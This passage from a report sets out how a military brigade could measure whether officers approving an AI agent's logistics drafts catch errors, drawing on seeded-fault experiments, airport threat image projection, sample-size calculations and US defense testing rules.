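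People did worse in *EduPanel* (2026), which planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Human experts caught 44 percent of the errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings, a *d*′ of about 1.1. They caught 29 percent of two-point errors and 55 percent of four-point errors. They often recognized that the AI's ratings were wrong but rarely revised their own. The brigade should therefore score what officers do with a draft and ask separately what they noticed, because an officer who saw the wrong quantity and approved it anyway doesn't need a better display.

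The meaning of "hit" also varies between studies. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means accepting correct advice, which is closer to approving a sound draft than to catching a faulty one. The study counts only cases in which the person first disagreed with the AI, which avoids the ambiguity in the West Point study's figures for algorithm aversion.

### Planted images in airport screening

Airports have tested baggage screeners with fake threats for a quarter of a century. In 2000 the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced software that adds fictional images of guns and other threats to baggage X-rays and records whether the screener responds, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). The images should also reduce the rare-target effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

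In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed four years of records from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and 1,199,838 planted images of fictional threats. Software planted an image in 2.9 percent of bags. When a screener pressed the button for a suspected threat, the software immediately showed her whether the threat was fictional. If it was, she examined the bag again without the image.

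The researchers compared these results with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted images also found more real items, so the planted images are a useful test. But screeners caught only 79 percent of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. A brigade should likewise expect reviewers to catch fewer of the agent's own mistakes than of the seeded ones.

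Scores on the planted images rose over the four years, to around 90 percent. Screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognize the images, since the airport was required to replace only a small part of its library each year. The study also has no false alarm rate, because screeners reject many bags for harmless items such as large bottles of liquid, so it can't show whether the best screeners were better at recognizing threats or just more willing to flag a bag.

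The airport needed between 93 and 189 images per screener, depending on the half-year, to distinguish strong screeners from weak ones with minimal reliability. Decisions that affect the individual screener, such as compulsory retraining, call for a stricter standard, which required 159 to 324 images. If reviewing drafts requires similar numbers, 20 seeded errors are too few for a brigade to judge a lieutenant.

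### A test for the brigade

The staff first has to agree on what counts as a fault. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses an example from Langer and colleagues, who treat human oversight as a signal detection task. An overseer sees that a hiring system selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, but she or her supervisor may have to decide whether that difference is unfair. The brigade's staff likewise has to decide beforehand whether a travel time that is five minutes off counts as a fault. Otherwise, nobody can say whether approving the draft was a mistake.

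The tester then takes sound drafts and puts one fault in each.

| Fault | Example | Where the reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | The convoy order sends fuel to a battalion that didn't ask for it | The units' fuel requests |
| Wrong quantity | The requisition asks for 40 track assemblies instead of 14 | The mechanics' notes |
| Stale source | The edit marks A-11 ready because of Monday's repair, but a mechanic recorded a new fault on Tuesday | The latest repair log |
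| Omitted constraint | The convoy order leaves out a bridge's weight limit | The engineers' report |

The best faults to test with are ones the agent has made before, such as the wrong unit designations that the captains found at Fort Polk. Someone who knows the subject should try to find each fault, with unlimited time and the same sources as the reviewer. If that person can't find it, missing it in the test isn't evidence that the reviewer was inattentive.

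In a test of reviewers, the mix of seeded faults matters as much as their number. *EverydayBench* (2026) seeded 472 faults to test automated judges. The simplest judge caught 97 percent of citations swapped for ones on an unrelated site, but only 74 percent each of altered values and substituted names. A test using only swapped citations would have made it look nearly perfect. The most elaborate judge caught 91 percent of all faults, compared with 81 percent for the simplest, but it also flagged 12 percent of 120 unaltered items. The simplest judge was not tested on those items, so part of the improvement could come from a greater tendency to flag any item. The four kinds of fault did not include omissions, which may be the hardest to find because the reviewer has nothing wrong to look at.

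About 3 percent of drafts should contain a seeded error, as at the airport. If four reviewers share 384 drafts in an eight-hour shift, that makes 11 or 12 seeded errors, or about three per reviewer. Seeding half the drafts would produce a catch rate much sooner, but the rate would be too high because reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare (the rare-target effect).

The test should cover quiet and busy periods, say 30 and 54 drafts an hour, and both the start and the end of a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss center for security research, describes a study of airport screeners whose detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. Easy and hard planted faults have to be spread evenly over these conditions. If the faults at the end of a shift are harder, the extra misses they cause will look like the effect of tiredness.

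The reviewers tested should be the people who will do the job, including the newest lieutenant and the night shift. They should review drafts under their usual deadlines and executive officer, because a test in which refusing a draft has no bad consequences for them can't show whether they are free to refuse one on the job.

Finally, the brigade needs to compare the gate with other arrangements. In an exercise, it can let the same faulty drafts go ahead without approval and count how many the convoy commander or the depot notices anyway. It can also try a better display or an independent second reviewer. For a similar comparison, *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) gave all its reviewers the same research paper and code, with the same inserted errors and a one-hour limit, but gave only some of them an AI assistant for auditing. The brigade can likewise test each arrangement with the same faults, provided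 that no officer sees the same fault twice.

### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose reviewers catch all of 60 seeded errors. If their true miss rate is *m*, the chance of a perfect score in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *m*)ⁿ

Reviewers who miss 4.9 percent of errors have a 5 percent chance of catching all 60 in a test. A perfect score therefore puts the upper limit on the true miss rate at about 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit. To lower it to 1 percent, reviewers would have to catch about 300 errors without a miss. If the 60 errors include 15 of each type, catching every omitted constraint still allows a miss rate of up to 18 percent for that type.

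These calculations account only for chance. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) compared a program's labels of AI agents' behavior with a human reviewer's. On one question they agreed in 67 of 67 cases, which gives a 95 percent interval of 94.6 to 100 percent for the rate of agreement. But the reviewer could see the program's labels, and in all 67 cases had confirmed the whole set of labels in one step. A larger sample wouldn't have fixed this problem. Whoever certifies which of the brigade's drafts are sound should inspect the vehicles without seeing what the agent wrote.

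Real reviewers will miss some errors, so the brigade should decide before testing what catch rate would justify each gate. With the invented figures from the cost rule, that rate is about 11 percent for the readiness edit, 20 percent for the convoy order and 41 percent for the track requisition. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 60 faults in each action's test. The 95 percent interval for the catch rate runs from about 37 to 63 percent, which is high enough to justify the first two gates but doesn't settle whether to keep the third. If the catch rate stayed at 50 percent, it would take a test with about 120 faulty requisitions to show that the third gate is justified.

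Comparing two displays takes more seeded errors. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a better display raises the catch rate from 50 to 65 percent, the brigade would need about 170 seeded errors with each display. If 3 percent of drafts contain a seeded error, that takes more than 11,000 drafts, or about 30 shifts. Results from the same person aren't fully independent, so results from four officers are less certain than the formulas suggest. Several brigades could pool their results if they use the same screen and the same kinds of error.

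### Seeding errors in live work

A test on a copy of the system can't harm real records, but once the agent is live, an officer who approves a seeded error could put 12 broken vehicles on the ready list. Software outside the agent should keep a fingerprint of every seeded draft and block that draft after the officer decides, whatever she decides. The screen should then reveal the test at once, before she tells anyone about the draft, and show her the original version to review. At the end of each shift, someone should confirm that the number of seeded drafts blocked equals the number inserted.

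If reviewers miss half of 11 or 12 seeded errors a day, the block that keeps those errors out of the records has to work about 2,100 times a year. If it fails once in a thousand, the test adds about two false entries a year. The agent also must not treat a seeded draft as an example to copy. For urgent convoy orders, the delay alone is a good reason to test only in exercises.

Reviewers may behave differently because they know about the test. The airport's screeners knew that the software was monitoring them. Keeping such a program secret from officers for long would be difficult and would damage trust. The brigade can announce that it seeds errors without saying when. If the seeding never stops, the extra care also becomes part of ordinary work.

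The tests work less well if reviewers can recognize them. Buser and colleagues cite a finding that about a third of one airport's planted images looked unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that artificial images may make the method less effective. An odd time stamp or wording that the agent never uses can reveal that a draft was planted. Officers may also approve a strange order because they assume it is a test, or stop checking it once the screen confirms that it isn't one.

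The brigade can check the seeded results against the agent's real mistakes. Suppose reviewers correctly refuse ten of 1,000 real drafts and approve 985. An inspector checks 200 of the approved drafts and finds two faults. That suggests about ten faults in all 985, and a catch rate of about 50 percent. But with only two faults found, the true rate could be from about 22 to 89 percent. Audits are too imprecise to replace seeded errors, but they can expose a large gap between the two results, as they would here if the seeded catch rate were 95 percent, which is above that range.

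### What US defense rules require

The Pentagon has rules for testing people together with AI, but they largely leave out language-model agents. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (December 2024), which governs tests under realistic conditions, requires a strategy for evaluating human-machine teams. Testers must also assess whether users can recognize unexpected behavior and react in time to prevent harm, which comes close to measuring a catch rate. However, the manual as issued doesn't apply to generative AI. The department promised to update it when test procedures mature.

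The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) tells testers to measure whether users' trust matches the system's performance, and to judge training on representative troops instead of engineers or "golden" crews. It also suggests evaluating users again after fielding, because people often become less engaged as AI takes over their tasks. This guidebook also leaves generative AI to later editions. It treats bots that follow fixed rules as ordinary software, which has well-established test methods, so a supply office that replaces such a bot with an agent will find less guidance on how to test it.

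Congress has focused on the models. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the 2026 defense authorization act, gives a new assessment team until June 1, 2027 to finish its framework. The department must then assess its major AI systems by January 1, 2028. The framework must include performance standards and test procedures, but the section doesn't mention reviewers or human-machine teams, so a model could pass its assessment without anyone testing the officers who approve its drafts. Congress also set no performance thresholds, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA*.

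U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) is more relevant. It tasks the act's committee on future AI with assessing how advanced AI would affect commanders, including people's ability to override it, and reporting by January 31, 2027. Another section of the act promotes sandboxes where staff can try AI "without affecting operational systems," which would suit a brigade's test before fielding.

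In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, asked companies for a standard way to test any AI system. The unit wants to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, according to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026). If the person's job is to approve drafts, comparing AI alone with the team would test the results with and without human approval.

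The department may struggle to enforce any of this. Courtney notes that each service sets its own sample sizes and statistical methods, so one service need not accept another's results. The office that issued the manual has also lost many of its civilian staff. The cuts reduced its capacity to oversee testing for the 173 programs on its list, and some remaining staff were handling programs outside their expertise, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

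No published military test appears to have measured how often reviewers catch errors in paperwork drafted by AI agents. The Air Force's planning trials come closest, but their published results don't include a catch rate. The third trial brought in allied operators, according to ExecutiveGov's *US, Allies Test AI-Enabled Human-Machine Teaming in Coalition Battle Management Sprint*.
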